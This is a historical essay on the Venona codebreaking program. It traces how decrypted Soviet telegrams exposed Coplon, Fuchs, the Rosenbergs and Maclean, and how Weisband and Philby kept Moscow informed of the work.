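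Most cover names in the telegrams remain unidentified. Most of the unidentified names in the New York messages appear three times or fewer, so investigators had few facts to compare. Some identifications, including that of the State Department official Alger Hiss, are still disputed.

### Judith Coplon and the planted document

The agent SIMA first appeared in a translation in 1947. A telegram from New York dated 8 January 1945 reported her transfer to the Justice Department's headquarters in Washington. Very few people would have made that move at that time, and employment records could identify them. Lamphere later wrote that the date of the transfer settled the question of who SIMA was. In December 1948 the FBI identified her as Judith Coplon, a young analyst whom the KGB had recruited in 1944.

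Coplon still worked at the Justice Department, where she could learn about FBI investigations of foreign agents. Many other people in the telegrams had lost their access to secrets by the time Gardner read about them, but the FBI had a chance of catching Coplon in the act.

Surveillance produced no proof at first, so to trap her the FBI wrote a false but believable secret document and sent it through her office. On 4 March 1949 FBI agents arrested her in New York with Valentin Gubitchev, a Soviet employee of the United Nations who worked for the KGB. Hatch writes that she was passing the document at the time. Benson and Warner say the agents found the planted papers in her purse, which suggests she had not yet handed them over.

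At Judith Coplon's trial, Lamphere had to explain, without mentioning the telegrams, how the FBI had come to suspect her. He testified that the information came from a reliable "confidential informant" and not from a wiretap. This was accurate as far as it went, but most listeners would have assumed the informant was a person.

The FBI used wiretaps later in the case, and the defence found out. Time's *Trials* describes an agent who listened to Gubitchev's telephone for six months, eight hours a day, and heard five conversations. A tap on the Coplon family's telephone in Brooklyn was more useful, because the FBI learned from it that Coplon planned to go to New York on the day of the arrest. Gubitchev's lawyer, Abraham Pomerantz, tried to show that the whole case rested on inadmissible evidence.

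Juries convicted Coplon twice, in Washington and in New York, but appeals courts overturned both verdicts, partly because of the wiretaps. She was never retried. The Justice Department formally dropped the case in 1967, according to "The Soviet Espionage Threat," a chapter in Athan Theoharis's *Chasing Spies* (2002).

The ban on using decrypts only partly caused this outcome. It forced prosecutors to rely on what the FBI had gathered after identifying her, some of it from the wiretaps. But producing the telegrams in court would not have made the wiretaps legal.

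### From Fuchs to the Rosenbergs

Later in 1949 the telegrams led to Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb in the United States as part of a British team. The KGB had given him the cover name REST and later CHARLES. One telegram quoted a scientific paper, and the FBI found that Fuchs had written it. A colleague could have passed on a copy, but Coldspur notes that details of Fuchs's life and movements confirmed the match.

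NSA dates the identification of Fuchs to the summer of 1949. Benson and Warner put it in September, and the FBI's memorandum to Gardner about Fuchs is dated the 26th of that month. Three days earlier, Truman had announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. In a telegram of April 1945 that is only partly readable, Moscow had described Fuchs's information on the bomb as "of great value". Moscow added that his latest report was the first from New York to cover electromagnetic separation, a way to obtain the type of uranium that a bomb needs.

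Fuchs was by then a senior scientist at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre. British investigators could not confront him with the telegrams without exposing the source, so they needed him to talk. They questioned him late in 1949, and he confessed on 24 January 1950. His confession and later ones gave the FBI most of the remaining links:

| Link | From Venona | From confessions |
|---|---|---|
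| Klaus Fuchs | His paper and movements matched REST and CHARLES, September 1949 | He confessed in January 1950 |
| Harry Gold, his courier | Not the lead that the FBI followed | Fuchs's information led to Gold's arrest on 22 May |
| David Greenglass | In February Lamphere suspected that CALIBRE was an enlisted man at Los Alamos | Gold's information helped to identify him; he confessed on 15 June |
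| Julius Rosenberg | Late in June the FBI matched him to ANTENNA and LIBERAL | Greenglass, his brother-in-law, had already named him |

The FBI questioned Rosenberg, a New York engineer, on 16 June, the day after Greenglass confessed. Agents followed him for a month and arrested him on 17 July. Venona started the investigations that led to Rosenberg and helped identify Greenglass, but the FBI learned Rosenberg's name from Greenglass's confession before it recognised him in the telegrams.

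Gardner's first special report had contained the detail about the wife named Ethel since August 1947. It matched Ethel Rosenberg, who was 29 in November 1944 and had married Julius in 1939, but the FBI did not make the connection for nearly three years. Coplon's transfer had pointed to one department's staff records, but no comparable file would list American men with a 29-year-old wife named Ethel, so the clue was more useful for confirming a suspect than for finding one.

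The telegrams might have led to Rosenberg without the confessions, because they contained other facts about him and the codebreakers were still filling in gaps. But the FBI would then have had no witness, and the 1951 trial depended on testimony from Greenglass, his wife Ruth and Gold. The jury convicted both Rosenbergs, and the government executed them on 19 June 1953.

The evidence against Ethel was much weaker than the evidence against Julius. Benson and Warner count two messages that implicated her. According to Theoharis, the telegrams show that she knew of her husband's activities but was not a co-conspirator. Hatch disagrees and holds that the government knew from the decrypts that both were guilty. The telegram of 27 November 1944 gives Theoharis limited support, since it says only that she knew about the work. Another, from September 1944, is harder to reconcile with his view because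 it reports that the couple had recommended Ruth Greenglass to the KGB. Neither telegram shows Ethel stealing or passing on secrets herself.

Secrecy could therefore harm a defendant as well as protect one. Ethel Rosenberg's lawyers never saw the telegrams, so they could not argue that the KGB's own messages gave her a minor role. The same messages would have destroyed her husband's defence.

### The leak in Canberra

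Moscow kept using the faulty pads on its link with Canberra into 1948. NSA says the codebreakers never read any Venona telegram as it was being sent, but the Canberra material was much more recent than the New York telegrams of 1944.

For the period after mid-1946, investigators could see some of what Moscow told its officers in Canberra but not what those officers reported. Coldspur cites the late Denis Lenihan, a researcher who catalogued the Australian telegrams and found that codebreakers had read nothing sent from Canberra to Moscow after May 1946. All the 1948 messages in Coldspur's collection went from Moscow to Canberra. Coldspur does not establish whether the rest were unbreakable or are still secret. The last duplicate pages may simply have been in pads for messages from Moscow.

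In the most damaging telegrams, from March 1946, the KGB sent Moscow the contents of secret British papers on postwar defence planning. Britain had shared the papers with Australia, and KGB agents had obtained them through the Department of External Affairs in Canberra. This was an easier starting point than a cover name, because investigators could compare the telegrams with the British originals and ask which Australian officials had handled the papers.

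Percy Sillitoe, head of the British Security Service, flew to Australia in February 1948 to warn the prime minister, Ben Chifley. At first he concealed that the information came from codebreaking, which made the warning less persuasive because Australian officials had to take a serious charge against their own government on trust. Later that year the United States stopped sending Australia classified information.

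Chifley founded the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation in March 1949, largely to deal with the leak and regain his allies' confidence. No Australian stood trial for the leak. Nigel West's *A Matter of Trust* traces the affair to an American listening station near Darwin that happened to pick up Soviet radio messages. Coldspur dismisses this as romantic fiction, because the telegrams had gone through commercial cable companies.

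### Theodore Hall and the ban on using decrypts in court

In 1949 or 1950 Gardner translated a 1944 telegram about the recruitment of Theodore Hall, a young Harvard physicist working at Los Alamos. The telegram gave his real name, and the FBI soon worked out that he was the agent later messages called MLAD, Russian for "youngster".

The telegrams offered more direct evidence against Hall than against Rosenberg, whom investigators had to identify from details about his life. FBI agents questioned Hall in 1951, but he did not confess and the government never charged him. Benson and Warner think this was probably because prosecutors could not have made a case without revealing the codebreaking. Theoharis, who notes that the FBI learned about Hall and Rosenberg at almost the same time, finds the difference in their treatment puzzling.

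The confessions explain much of the difference between the Rosenberg and Hall cases. Greenglass and Gold were willing to testify at the Rosenberg trial, but the government had no such witness against Hall. The secrecy rule would not have prevented Hall's prosecution if the FBI had found evidence outside Venona.

The telegrams might also not have convicted Hall. The KGB officers who wrote them were beyond the reach of an American court, so no defence lawyer could have cross-examined them. Gardner would have had to explain how he recovered each word and what might have stood in the gaps. Hall's real name would have removed one difficulty, but a lawyer could still have argued that a KGB officer was exaggerating to impress Moscow. The ban kept prosecutors from trying to use the telegrams, but nobody knows how often a judge would have admitted them.

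Theoharis points out that the results were uneven. The telegrams confirmed what Bentley had said about two groups of agents in Washington, but the government indicted none of the members she had named whose involvement the telegrams confirmed. It did convict William Remington, another official she had accused, of perjury, although no decrypted telegram shows him giving her information.

The public could not tell which accusations had strong evidence. Benson and Warner write that some anti-Communists suspected, correctly, that the government knew of spies who were still free. They also write that critics of the loyalty investigations sensed officials were holding something back, and wondered whether people such as Rosenberg and Coplon were scapegoats. Releasing the decrypts could have settled some of these arguments, but not all, because many cover names were still unidentified.

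### Who was allowed to know

Army officials also restricted access to the secret within the government. The British liaison officers at Arlington Hall learned of the breakthrough before the FBI did. The CIA waited much longer. Some of its officers belonged to a joint counterintelligence centre with the Army and Navy, and the centre received Gardner's first special report. When the centre asked for more reports early in 1949, Clarke apparently told his staff to give it nothing.

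Sources differ slightly on when the CIA was admitted to Venona. NSA says the CIA was officially briefed in 1953. Benson and Warner report that William Harvey, a CIA counterintelligence officer, received a formal briefing in August 1952, but that the CIA got its first translations in 1953, after Frank Rowlett had moved there from the codebreaking service. For practical purposes 1953 is the better date, since a briefing without translations would have been little help in an investigation.

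The restrictions left most of the investigative work to the FBI for several years, and the FBI relied on Lamphere for the most important contacts with Arlington Hall. Benson and Warner think the government almost certainly missed opportunities as a result. On 9 February 1950, two weeks after Fuchs confessed, an official complained in a memorandum that the committee responsible for atomic intelligence had not received useful information from counterespionage. Knowing what Fuchs had given Moscow could have helped the committee judge how far the Soviet bomb project had advanced.

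Officials had good reasons for caution while they thought the secret was safe, because a suspect who learned about the telegrams might flee and Moscow might warn others. But Weisband had been inside Arlington Hall since 1944, and from the autumn of 1949 Kim Philby was warning Moscow about the investigations, so the KGB knew more about Venona than most of the CIA did. AFSA gave the translations a restricted codeword, BRIDE, only in August 1950, three months after it suspended Weisband.

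### Was President Truman told?

Truman's public statements suggest that he did not know about Venona. In 1948 he dismissed the accusations against Hiss as a "red herring". In his 1956 memoirs he wrote that the security agencies had kept the country "almost totally free of sabotage and espionage" during the war. Benson and Warner conclude that he was either never briefed or did not understand the importance of what he heard. They find it odd that nobody would have told him, but know of no definite evidence that anyone did.

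Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who led a commission on government secrecy in the 1990s, was certain that nobody had told President Truman about Venona. A bulletin from the CIA Center for the Study of Intelligence (2000) discusses the FBI memorandum of 18 October 1949 that convinced him. The memorandum records a dispute between Clarke and Admiral Earl Stone, the head of AFSA. Stone wanted to tell Truman and CIA director Roscoe Hillenkoetter. Clarke "vehemently disagreed", and General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, sided with him. Bradley said he would personally inform the president if the material ever required it.

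The memorandum is good evidence that Stone and Clarke believed Truman had not been told by October 1949, since otherwise they would have had little to argue about. It does not cover his remaining three years and three months in office. Fuchs, Greenglass and Rosenberg were all exposed in that period, and any of those cases could have led Bradley to act on his promise. Bradley could have told Truman in conversation, leaving no record.

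Truman may also have learned what Venona revealed without learning the source. Hoover wrote to White House officials about the atomic spy cases in May and July 1950, and his letters could have described suspects without mentioning the decrypted telegrams. Truman's denials do not prove that he was unaware of Venona, because he would have had to keep it secret if he knew. Secrecy is a less convincing explanation for the denials in his memoirs, where he could have left the subject out. The evidence favours Moynihan's view, especially for the years before October 1949.

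## 1949 to 1951: Kim Philby and the search for HOMER

Harold "Kim" Philby arrived in Washington in October 1949 as liaison to the FBI and the CIA for MI6, the British foreign intelligence service. He had been a Soviet agent for about fifteen years. Soviet intelligence had recruited him in the 1930s along with four other Cambridge graduates: Donald Maclean, Guy Burgess, Anthony Blunt and John Cairncross. Philby joined MI6 early in the war, and by 1944 he was running its work against Soviet spies. Some people expected him to become chief of MI6.

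Philby knew about the codebreaking before he crossed the Atlantic. According to Coldspur's *Dick White's Devilish Plot*, a study of the British files on Maclean, the MI6 officer Maurice Oldfield briefed him in London in late September and explained that old Soviet telegrams had revealed a spy in the British embassy in Washington in 1944 and 1945. Part of Philby's new job was to help find this spy, who had the cover name HOMER and was in fact Maclean.

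### What Philby received

Peter Dwyer, Philby's predecessor, stayed on for some months. Lamphere had been giving Dwyer Venona translations, and Arlington Hall occasionally sent him material directly. Philip Howse, GCHQ's man at Arlington Hall, wrote numbered letters to his headquarters about the codebreakers' progress, and at least three of the 1949 letters also went to Dwyer. Philby presumably took over the file.

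Philby's own supply of Venona material is better documented. On 21 April 1950 Howse began sending GCHQ a new series of reports, marked XY, with translations and commentary. NSA's internal history concludes that Philby had access to every issue from the first to at least the twenty-ninth, dated 1 June 1951, an average of one a fortnight. Howse's distribution list still included Philby on 2 July, three weeks after Philby had gone home.

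Philby rarely went to Arlington Hall. Gardner remembered meeting him a couple of times in a conference room beside Clarke's office, where Gardner described his progress and Philby had nothing to say. In 1955 Gardner also wrote that Philby had attended some of the conferences "over the worksheets", so he had seen the method as well as the results. Weisband was the one looking over Gardner's shoulder in December 1946 as Gardner broke into the 1944 telegram listing the atomic scientists. Some books say it was Philby, a mistake that NSA thinks probably started with Peter Wright.

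Weisband could tell Moscow that its telegrams were becoming readable, while Philby could see which cover names the codebreakers had found, what the telegrams revealed about each agent, and whom the FBI and the British suspected. This let the KGB judge which agents were in immediate danger and which could safely stay in place.

It is harder to establish how much of this Philby passed on, because the evidence comes mainly from Soviet sources. Philby wrote his memoir, *My Silent War*, in Moscow and gave few dates. Yuri Modin, the KGB officer who handled the Cambridge spies in London, published his own account decades later. Notes that the KGB archivist Vasili Mitrokhin brought to Britain are probably more reliable. They identify Philby's handler in New York as Makayev and show that Burgess carried messages to Makayev. Coldspur's *Kim Philby in 1951* says that Philby later met Makayev himself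 and insisted that the KGB get Maclean out.

### "Material G"

Gardner had come across references to "Material G" in 1947, in telegrams that the KGB's Washington office had sent in 1945. By the beginning of February 1949 the codebreakers knew that these telegrams quoted secret messages of the British Foreign Office. In a short paper Gardner offered three explanations for the letter:

- It could be a label for a type of material, since G is the fourth letter of the Russian alphabet. But there was no Material A or Material B.
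- It could stand for Lord Halifax, the wartime ambassador, because Russian has no H and often uses G instead.
- It could be the first letter of the name or cover name of whoever was supplying the messages.

The third explanation soon prevailed, but at first the codebreakers were at least as interested in the stolen British messages as in who had stolen them. If the Foreign Office could find the originals in its files, Arlington Hall would know what text the KGB clerk had enciphered and could use it to recover more of the codebook.

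The search for the spy fell mainly to MI5, the British Security Service, and the Foreign Office. Throughout 1949 they collected lists of embassy staff and checked the backgrounds of secretaries and cipher clerks. On 19 November, Philby sent a memorandum to Robert Mackenzie, the embassy's security officer, suggesting that the spy was someone more senior. He cited the evidence of Walter Krivitsky, a Soviet intelligence officer who had defected and told the British in 1940 about a spy in the Foreign Office. George Carey Foster, the Foreign Office's head of security, responded with a list of six diplomats that included Maclean.

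Coldspur suggests that Philby, although he was a Soviet agent, gave the tip because he thought Maclean was already doomed and wanted to protect himself. The tip also let Philby seem helpful without pointing only at Maclean, because Krivitsky had said that the spy went to Eton and Oxford, and Maclean had been at Cambridge. In 1951 Mackenzie used this detail to argue that HOMER was another diplomat, Paul Gore-Booth, whose surname also looked more like GOMER, the Russian spelling of the codename.

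A few weeks later, on 31 January 1950, Dick White, who ran MI5's counter-espionage division, proposed dropping the inquiry until better evidence appeared, because there were too many names to check. The Foreign Office objected in March and offered to take over the investigation, so White gave way. Coldspur suspects that White wanted to avoid another scandal, since the police were about to arrest Fuchs. The timing fits, but the long staff lists were a real obstacle.

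### How G became Maclean

The clues lay in telegrams from two KGB offices, and the codebreakers read them years apart:

| KGB telegram to Moscow | What it revealed | When read |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1945 | "Material G" came from British diplomatic messages | From 1947 |
| New York, 5 September 1944 | HOMER said that Roosevelt and Churchill would meet in Quebec | Partly in 1947 or 1948 |
| New York, 7 September 1944 | HOMER's summary of information for the Quebec meeting | Opening, with his name, in early 1951 |
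| New York, 28 June 1944 | A KGB officer had met GOMMER, whose wife was in New York expecting a child | Clue about the wife by 31 March 1951 |

Coldspur finds the delay hard to believe. Gardner reported the name HOMER in September 1947, but according to a review written in October 1951, the codebreakers did not solve the opening containing the name until 1951. The fuller version of that review in NSA's history resolves the contradiction. Gardner's 1947 report concerned the telegram of 5 September, and the opening solved in 1951 was from the telegram of 7 September.

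The first of these telegrams did not point clearly to the embassy either. Many American officials also knew about the Quebec meeting, and Gardner saw nothing in the message to connect HOMER with the stolen British material.

In August 1950 Carolyn Gray, a codebreaker at AFSA, recovered two more passages. One described work that included the personal telegrams between Churchill and Roosevelt. In the other, the KGB reported that "G." had recently been given one of Churchill's telegrams to decipher. G was therefore a person with access to embassy ciphers. AFSA told the British on 11 August and suggested that this person was also the source of Material G.

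On 30 March 1951, Howse suggested to GCHQ that G, HOMER and GOMMER were the same person. If so, investigators could combine the facts from all the telegrams, and the embassy spy must have visited New York in June 1944. The intelligence historian Nigel West writes that on 31 March two GCHQ codebreakers, Wilfred Bodsworth and Jeffrey Northbury, read that the spy's wife was staying there with her mother and was about to have a baby, which explained the visit.

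Coldspur doubts that the two discoveries came so close together and suspects that GCHQ had been withholding its result. This is possible, but the evidence is mostly the odd timing. Coldspur also asks why anyone needed Howse's suggestion if the June telegram already contained the clue about the wife. The clue could help identify GOMMER, but it did not show that GOMMER had leaked the embassy's messages.

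Maclean had served in the embassy in 1944, while his pregnant wife Melinda stayed in New York with her mother. On 28 March 1951 British officials were still discussing several dozen employees and focusing on four other men. By 12 April Arthur Martin of MI5 was telling Geoffrey Patterson, its representative in Washington, that Maclean was the leading suspect. On 17 April MI5 and the Foreign Office accepted that he was HOMER.

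Philby could follow the search for HOMER closely. Patterson discussed Howse's suggestion with him and Lamphere as soon as Howse made it. On 2 April Philby sent his chief in London, Stewart Menzies, another telegram linking HOMER to Krivitsky's warning.

The FBI learned much less. British officials feared a leak in Washington, so they let the Bureau believe that they still had several suspects. They intended to tell it about Maclean only the day before they questioned him. White later distinguished between the "real and notional aspects of the case", the notional aspects being for the Americans. Patterson and Philby both argued against the deception, so Philby, a KGB agent, must have known what London was hiding.

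### The warning through Burgess

Guy Burgess had joined the embassy in Washington in 1950 and lodged at Philby's house. On 1 March 1951 Virginia police stopped him for speeding three times in one day. After the state's governor complained, the ambassador arranged his recall. Burgess sailed from New York on 2 May and reached England on 7 May.

In his memoir, Philby presents Burgess's speeding as part of a plan to send him home with a warning for Maclean. Coldspur rejects this, with good reason. The plan depended on dangerous driving and an ambassador's reaction, and it took more than two months. Burgess could have asked for leave, and Philby could have sent a message much faster through Makayev. More likely, Burgess was recalled for ordinary bad behaviour and Philby made use of the journey.

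The evidence for what happened in London varies in quality:

| Date in 1951 | Event | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 9 May | Burgess met Maclean | MI5 surveillance |
| 17 May | The KGB approved an escape | Modin's memoir and KGB archives |
| Uncertain | Blunt proposed that Burgess should go as well | Modin's memoir |
| 24 May | British officials postponed Maclean's questioning | MI5 file |
| 25 May | Burgess and Maclean left England from Southampton | Undisputed |

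MI5 (2015) confirms that its officers saw Maclean meet Burgess shortly before the escape but did not recognise the danger, because nobody at MI5 yet suspected Burgess of being a Soviet agent. Blunt, a former MI5 officer, carried messages between the spies and Modin. Coldspur reports that on 9 May Blunt told Modin the search was down to three men. His information was out of date, since MI5 had settled on Maclean three weeks earlier.

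Coldspur's articles give conflicting accounts of whether Moscow's order of 17 May already included Burgess. In each account, the KGB sent Burgess because Maclean was in a poor state and it wanted someone to look after him on the journey.

The two men fled on the evening of Friday, 25 May, more than three weeks before MI5 planned to question Maclean. According to MI5 files, officials first chose 8 June, then moved the questioning to 18 June because Melinda Maclean was about to have another child. Herbert Morrison, the Foreign Secretary, approved the questioning on 25 May but did not bring the date forward, so the escape did not require a last-minute leak of his decision. Many books say that the men fled that evening because MI5 was going to question Maclean on Monday, 28 May, and Modin also gives that date.

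Maclean may also have realised without Philby's help that he was in trouble. He no longer received some secret papers, and MI5's surveillance was clumsy. Coldspur's *Third and Fourth Men* quotes a 1955 Foreign Office report that concluded the disappearance could be explained "quite independently of any warning". The Foreign Office had an interest in that conclusion, because it made a leak by one of its own people seem less likely.

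There is also evidence for the warning outside the Soviet accounts. In July 1963 the minister Edward Heath told Parliament that Philby had warned Maclean through Burgess, and that the government knew this partly from Philby's own admission. The warning is therefore well established. It gave the KGB time to organise Maclean's escape route, but it is less certain whether he would have been caught without it.

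### Fuchs and the Cohens

Philby did not save Klaus Fuchs. NSA says he reached Washington too late, since the codebreaking had identified Fuchs at about the same time. But the police arrested Fuchs only on 2 February 1950, more than three months after Philby arrived. If Philby learned the name from Dwyer or Lamphere in autumn 1949, the KGB had time to act.

Philby may not have had a safe way to report that Fuchs was a suspect. Burgess, his later courier, had not yet come to Washington. The KGB may also have hesitated to use the information, because few people had it and Fuchs's sudden disappearance would have put each of them under suspicion. Maclean's escape put Philby under suspicion in this way the following year.

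The arrests of Gold, Greenglass and Rosenberg between May and July 1950 show another limit to what Philby could do. By then he was receiving Howse's fortnightly summaries of old telegrams, but they were of little use against an investigation that no longer depended mainly on Venona. The FBI was moving from one confession to the next within days or weeks.

Morris and Lona Cohen, an American couple working for the KGB in New York, did get away. Lona had carried atomic secrets from New Mexico. The couple disappeared in the summer of 1950 and reached Moscow through Mexico. They later lived near London as the booksellers Peter and Helen Kroger, until the British police arrested them in 1961 for their part in another Soviet spy ring.

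Venona offers little evidence that Philby was responsible for the Cohens' escape. Morris Cohen was VOLUNTEER, the agent whom Benson could not yet identify in 1995, and one telegram falsely reported that VOLUNTEER had been killed at the front in Europe. Nobody at Arlington Hall could therefore have told Philby that the codebreakers were closing in on the Cohens. The KGB could read about the arrests of Gold and Greenglass in the newspapers, and those arrests gave it reason enough to move other agents who had handled atomic secrets. Philby might also have told the KGB roughly how much the FBI knew, though no document shows that he did.

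### How the escape exposed Philby

Before Burgess left Washington, Philby told him not to flee with Maclean. He could see that Burgess's flight would cast suspicion on Philby himself, because Burgess had just come from Philby's house and Philby knew about the search for HOMER. If Maclean had gone alone, MI5 might have blamed its own surveillance or the missing papers.

On 4 June 1951 Philby wrote to London with recollections that made Burgess look suspicious, but Menzies still decided the next day to recall him. On 6 June a visiting officer handed Philby a letter telling him that a formal order was coming. He was back in London by 12 June, when White interviewed him.

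Sillitoe and Martin were then on their way to Washington with a list of seven points against Philby. These included his Communist sympathies at Cambridge, his marriage to an Austrian Communist, and a hint from Krivitsky about a journalist in Spain, where Philby had reported on the civil war. Martin gave the list to Lamphere, who passed it to William Harvey at the CIA. Harvey presented a similar case to the CIA's director, Walter Bedell Smith, who told MI6 that Philby was no longer welcome.

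According to the dates in Coldspur, Menzies recalled Philby a week before Martin delivered the list. This rules out the conclusion of many accounts that the CIA forced Philby out of Washington. American pressure may still have ended his career. Menzies told him that he would have to resign, and Philby left MI6 in September with £4,000 instead of a pension.

On 12 December Helenus Milmo, a barrister who had worked for MI5, questioned Philby again. Milmo concluded that he was guilty, but Philby admitted nothing. Philby's former colleagues in MI6 disputed the findings within days.

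Without a confession, prosecutors had almost nothing to take to court. Living with Burgess was not a crime, and the evidence about Philby's past was circumstantial. According to a 1955 government paper, the inquiry into a possible warning had not found enough evidence "to warrant prosecution". Even a decrypted telegram naming Philby would have raised the same problems in court as the evidence against Theodore Hall.

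The codebreakers had not yet identified Philby. They had very little London traffic to work with, just some radio messages from September 1945, many of them poorly copied. Igor Gouzenko defected in Canada that same month. On 17 September Moscow told its London office that a report about the affair from an agent called STANLEY was correct. STANLEY was Philby, who had learned of the defection through his work at MI6.

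According to NSA, the codebreakers first recovered the name STANLEY in late September 1951, three months after Philby's recall. In a letter of October 1955, Gardner was still wondering who STANLEY was and how he could have known about Gouzenko. He also quoted a question in Parliament about Philby's "dubious third man activities". Gardner was evidently close to connecting STANLEY with Philby, but by then Philby had been out of MI6 for four years.

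New evidence came only in the early 1960s, when Flora Solomon, an old acquaintance of Philby's, told the British that he had once tried to recruit her. MI6 sent his friend Nicholas Elliott to Beirut, where Philby was working as a journalist, to offer him immunity in return for a full confession. Philby partially confessed in January 1963 and soon escaped to Moscow.

### The files opened in January 2025

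MI5 released 21 files on Philby in January 2025. The National Archives' *Confessions from the Cambridge Five* describes transcripts of White's interviews and an 89-page transcript of Milmo's. Philby tried to blame Burgess for alerting Maclean and often had no answer to Milmo's questions. Historians already knew that Philby had not confessed to Milmo, but they can now follow how he avoided doing so.

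The Cipher Brief's *A Cold War Spy Dossier Revealed* gives more weight to what Philby told White. It argues that he betrayed Burgess and Maclean by offering evidence that they were Soviet spies, and that he almost certainly never told the KGB. This is embarrassing for his reputation in Russia, but it did the two men little practical harm because they had already escaped. The article also claims that Philby denied knowing either man, which was implausible in the case of Burgess, who had been living in his house.

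The files also include Philby's 1963 confession. His written statement covers only 1932 to 1940, and he claimed in conversation with Elliott that he had stopped spying in 1946. He admitted telling Moscow about Konstantin Volkov, a Soviet intelligence officer in Turkey who had offered to defect to Britain in 1945. Soviet agents seized Volkov and his wife, and both were executed in Moscow.

The false date of 1946 matters most to the history of Venona. Philby received everything from Arlington Hall after that, so he could not have betrayed it if he had stopped spying in 1946. His admission that he warned Maclean contradicts his claim to have stopped, unless he meant Elliott to see the warning as a favour to an old friend.

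Coldspur's *Special Bulletin* points out that MI5 opened this set of files in June 1951, when its formal inquiry into Philby began. Earlier papers about him are scattered elsewhere. The new files are therefore a good source on his interrogations but a poor one on the twenty months when he was reading Venona reports.

### Which man did more harm?

Weisband and Philby both had access to Venona between October 1949 and May 1950. Benson describes an "imaginary hand-off" between them, because Philby arrived just as Weisband's access was shrinking. Nothing suggests that they knew of each other. The KGB had a source on the program for most of the years from 1945 to 1951.

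Neither man stopped the decryption. NSA says that by 1952 the codebreakers had broken almost all the readable KGB telegrams sent between Moscow and its New York and Washington offices in 1944 and 1945. They did much of that work while Philby was receiving the results.

Weisband probably did more damage to Western codebreaking than Philby, because he could also betray the BOURBON systems, most of which had already been lost when Philby arrived. Philby could damage investigators' use of Venona, and the clearest case is Maclean.

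That was a serious loss, because one confession could expose a whole network, as Fuchs's had. Maclean knew Burgess, Philby and other members of the Cambridge group, and if he had confessed in June 1951 he might have named them. MI5 questioned Cairncross that summer after finding his name in Maclean's office diary, but neither he nor Blunt confessed until 1964.

The rescue also did the KGB serious harm. Maclean was of little further use as a spy because he was already under suspicion and had lost access to secret papers, but Philby was still trusted in London and Washington. By letting Burgess go with Maclean, the KGB lost Philby, its best source on the investigations and a possible future head of MI6. It might have lost him anyway if Maclean had talked.

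A full comparison would have to include Philby's work outside Venona, such as his betrayal of Volkov. The intelligence historian Dan Lomas writes in *The beginning of the end for the Cambridge Five*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, that there is still no definitive assessment of the damage the five men did. The record on Weisband is even thinner.

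## 1951 to 2026: later decryption and the opening of the files

Venona ran for another 29 years after Philby left Washington in June 1951, although the KGB knew about it from two agents and had used up most of the duplicate pad pages. NSA says the program continued because the FBI, the CIA and the allied services kept asking for more. They were still following leads from the telegrams and hoped to identify more of the people behind the cover names. An agent recruited at 25 in 1944 would have been only 41 in 1960 and might by then have held a much more senior job.

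Officials also continued to hide the work from Moscow. In September 1953 Talbot de Malahide of the British Foreign Office conceded that the Russians could not stop the codebreakers from reading old messages, but he feared that they would take "defensive action" if they knew about it. His fear was reasonable, because after Philby's recall the KGB could no longer follow which agents the codebreakers had found. The codebreakers recovered STANLEY, Philby's own cover name, three months after he left. Coldspur calls this fear baffling, since Weisband and Philby had already told the Russians about the work.

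### New readings of old telegrams

Much of the later work was improving translations, and a few more words could change a telegram's meaning. In April 1948 Gardner translated most of a New York telegram from May 1944 but could not read its first 24 code groups. He took the telegram for a description of ANTENNA, later identified as Julius Rosenberg. By June 1950 the codebreakers had recovered the opening, which showed that Rosenberg was actually describing a friend, Al Sarant, whom he recruited for the KGB.

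The GRU's telegrams took much longer to decrypt than the KGB's. In 1949 and 1950 the mathematician Richard Leibler worked out new methods for attacking the Soviet diplomatic systems. Charles Condray used them in 1952 to propose an attack on messages whose openings nobody knew, and Hugh Gingerich programmed a computer to carry it out. The attack found reused additive, but the codebreakers read only about 50 telegrams from the GRU's New York office, all from 1943, and about 50 of the several thousand that its Washington office sent or received. The Washington telegrams dealt with routine matters such as visits to defence factories. Reports from spies there presumably went in a separate system, which the codebreakers never read.

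British codebreakers did not find a reused additive in the messages of the GRU's naval branch until 1957, and Britain began to exploit the messages in 1960. Britain and the United States eventually read some 300 naval telegrams sent between Washington and Moscow in 1943, including about half of those sent from Washington, but only a few from other years.

Fourteen of the naval telegrams concerned SALLY, an agent the Soviets landed in San Francisco from a freighter in 1943. The FBI later learned that she was a Soviet citizen born in Australia and had lived in the United States as Edna Patterson. She left suddenly in 1956, a year before the British breakthrough, so nobody could have used the telegrams to catch her.

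In the 1960s, Britain also read GRU telegrams sent from London. Nigel West credits British persistence for this and says the Americans had lost interest a decade earlier. He identifies two sources in the telegrams, INTELLIGENTSIA and NOBILITY, as the biologist J. B. S. Haldane and the film-maker Ivor Montagu.

### Closing the program

In 1977 William Crowell, acting chief of the NSA division that housed the remaining Venona staff, decided that the work should end in about two years. The staff asked the other agencies what they still needed and estimated the chances of finding more reused pages. In 1978 NSA set the end date at 1 October 1980. David Blee, the head of CIA counterintelligence, then invited the American and allied agencies to form a committee on how to use the remaining time.

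In those last two years NSA issued 39 first-time translations and revised eight others. Some of the new translations were significant, but mainly for research into old cases. Bill Kulp, one of the unit's last heads, reviewed the program in January 1980 and recommended closing it on schedule. His reasons were that the material was old, that investigators had trouble pursuing cases and finding supporting records, and that analysts had exhausted the most important messages. The first two reasons matter less to historians, who can study a case without a living suspect and can use archives that were closed in 1980.

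### How the secret came out

Retired officers and journalists revealed most of the story before the government did. David Martin's 1980 book described the duplicate pads, and in 1984 the British journalist Chapman Pincher used the names BRIDE, DRUG and VENONA in *Too Secret Too Long*. MI5 had forbidden West to use the word VENONA, so West wrote "U-TRAFFIC" instead. When West told his MI5 contact that a retired officer living in Tasmania would soon write a book about it, the contact assured him that the officer, Peter Wright, would not.

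Lamphere published *The FBI-KGB War* in 1986. He explained how the codebreakers and the FBI had worked together, but he could not name the program, and he wrote that NSA did not want him to reveal "certain aspects". Wright's *Spycatcher* named the program in 1987 and described much of the method. The British government banned the book, but readers brought in copies from the United States.

Lamphere also disclosed that the FBI had helped with the codebreaking. In 1944 its agents in New York had photographed Soviet papers, and some of these turned out to be the original texts of telegrams that Gardner was trying to read. *American Cryptology* calls the operation a burglary of Amtorg, the Soviet trading company, and says that the FBI handed over the results in 1948. Percy does not believe that the Bureau would have taken such a risk and then done nothing with the papers for four years, but the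 FBI did not learn about the telegrams until 1947 and had no reason before then to think that a codebreaker could use the papers. The story also fits Phillips's statement that the breakthrough of 1943 to 1946 owed nothing to original texts, because Gardner received them later.

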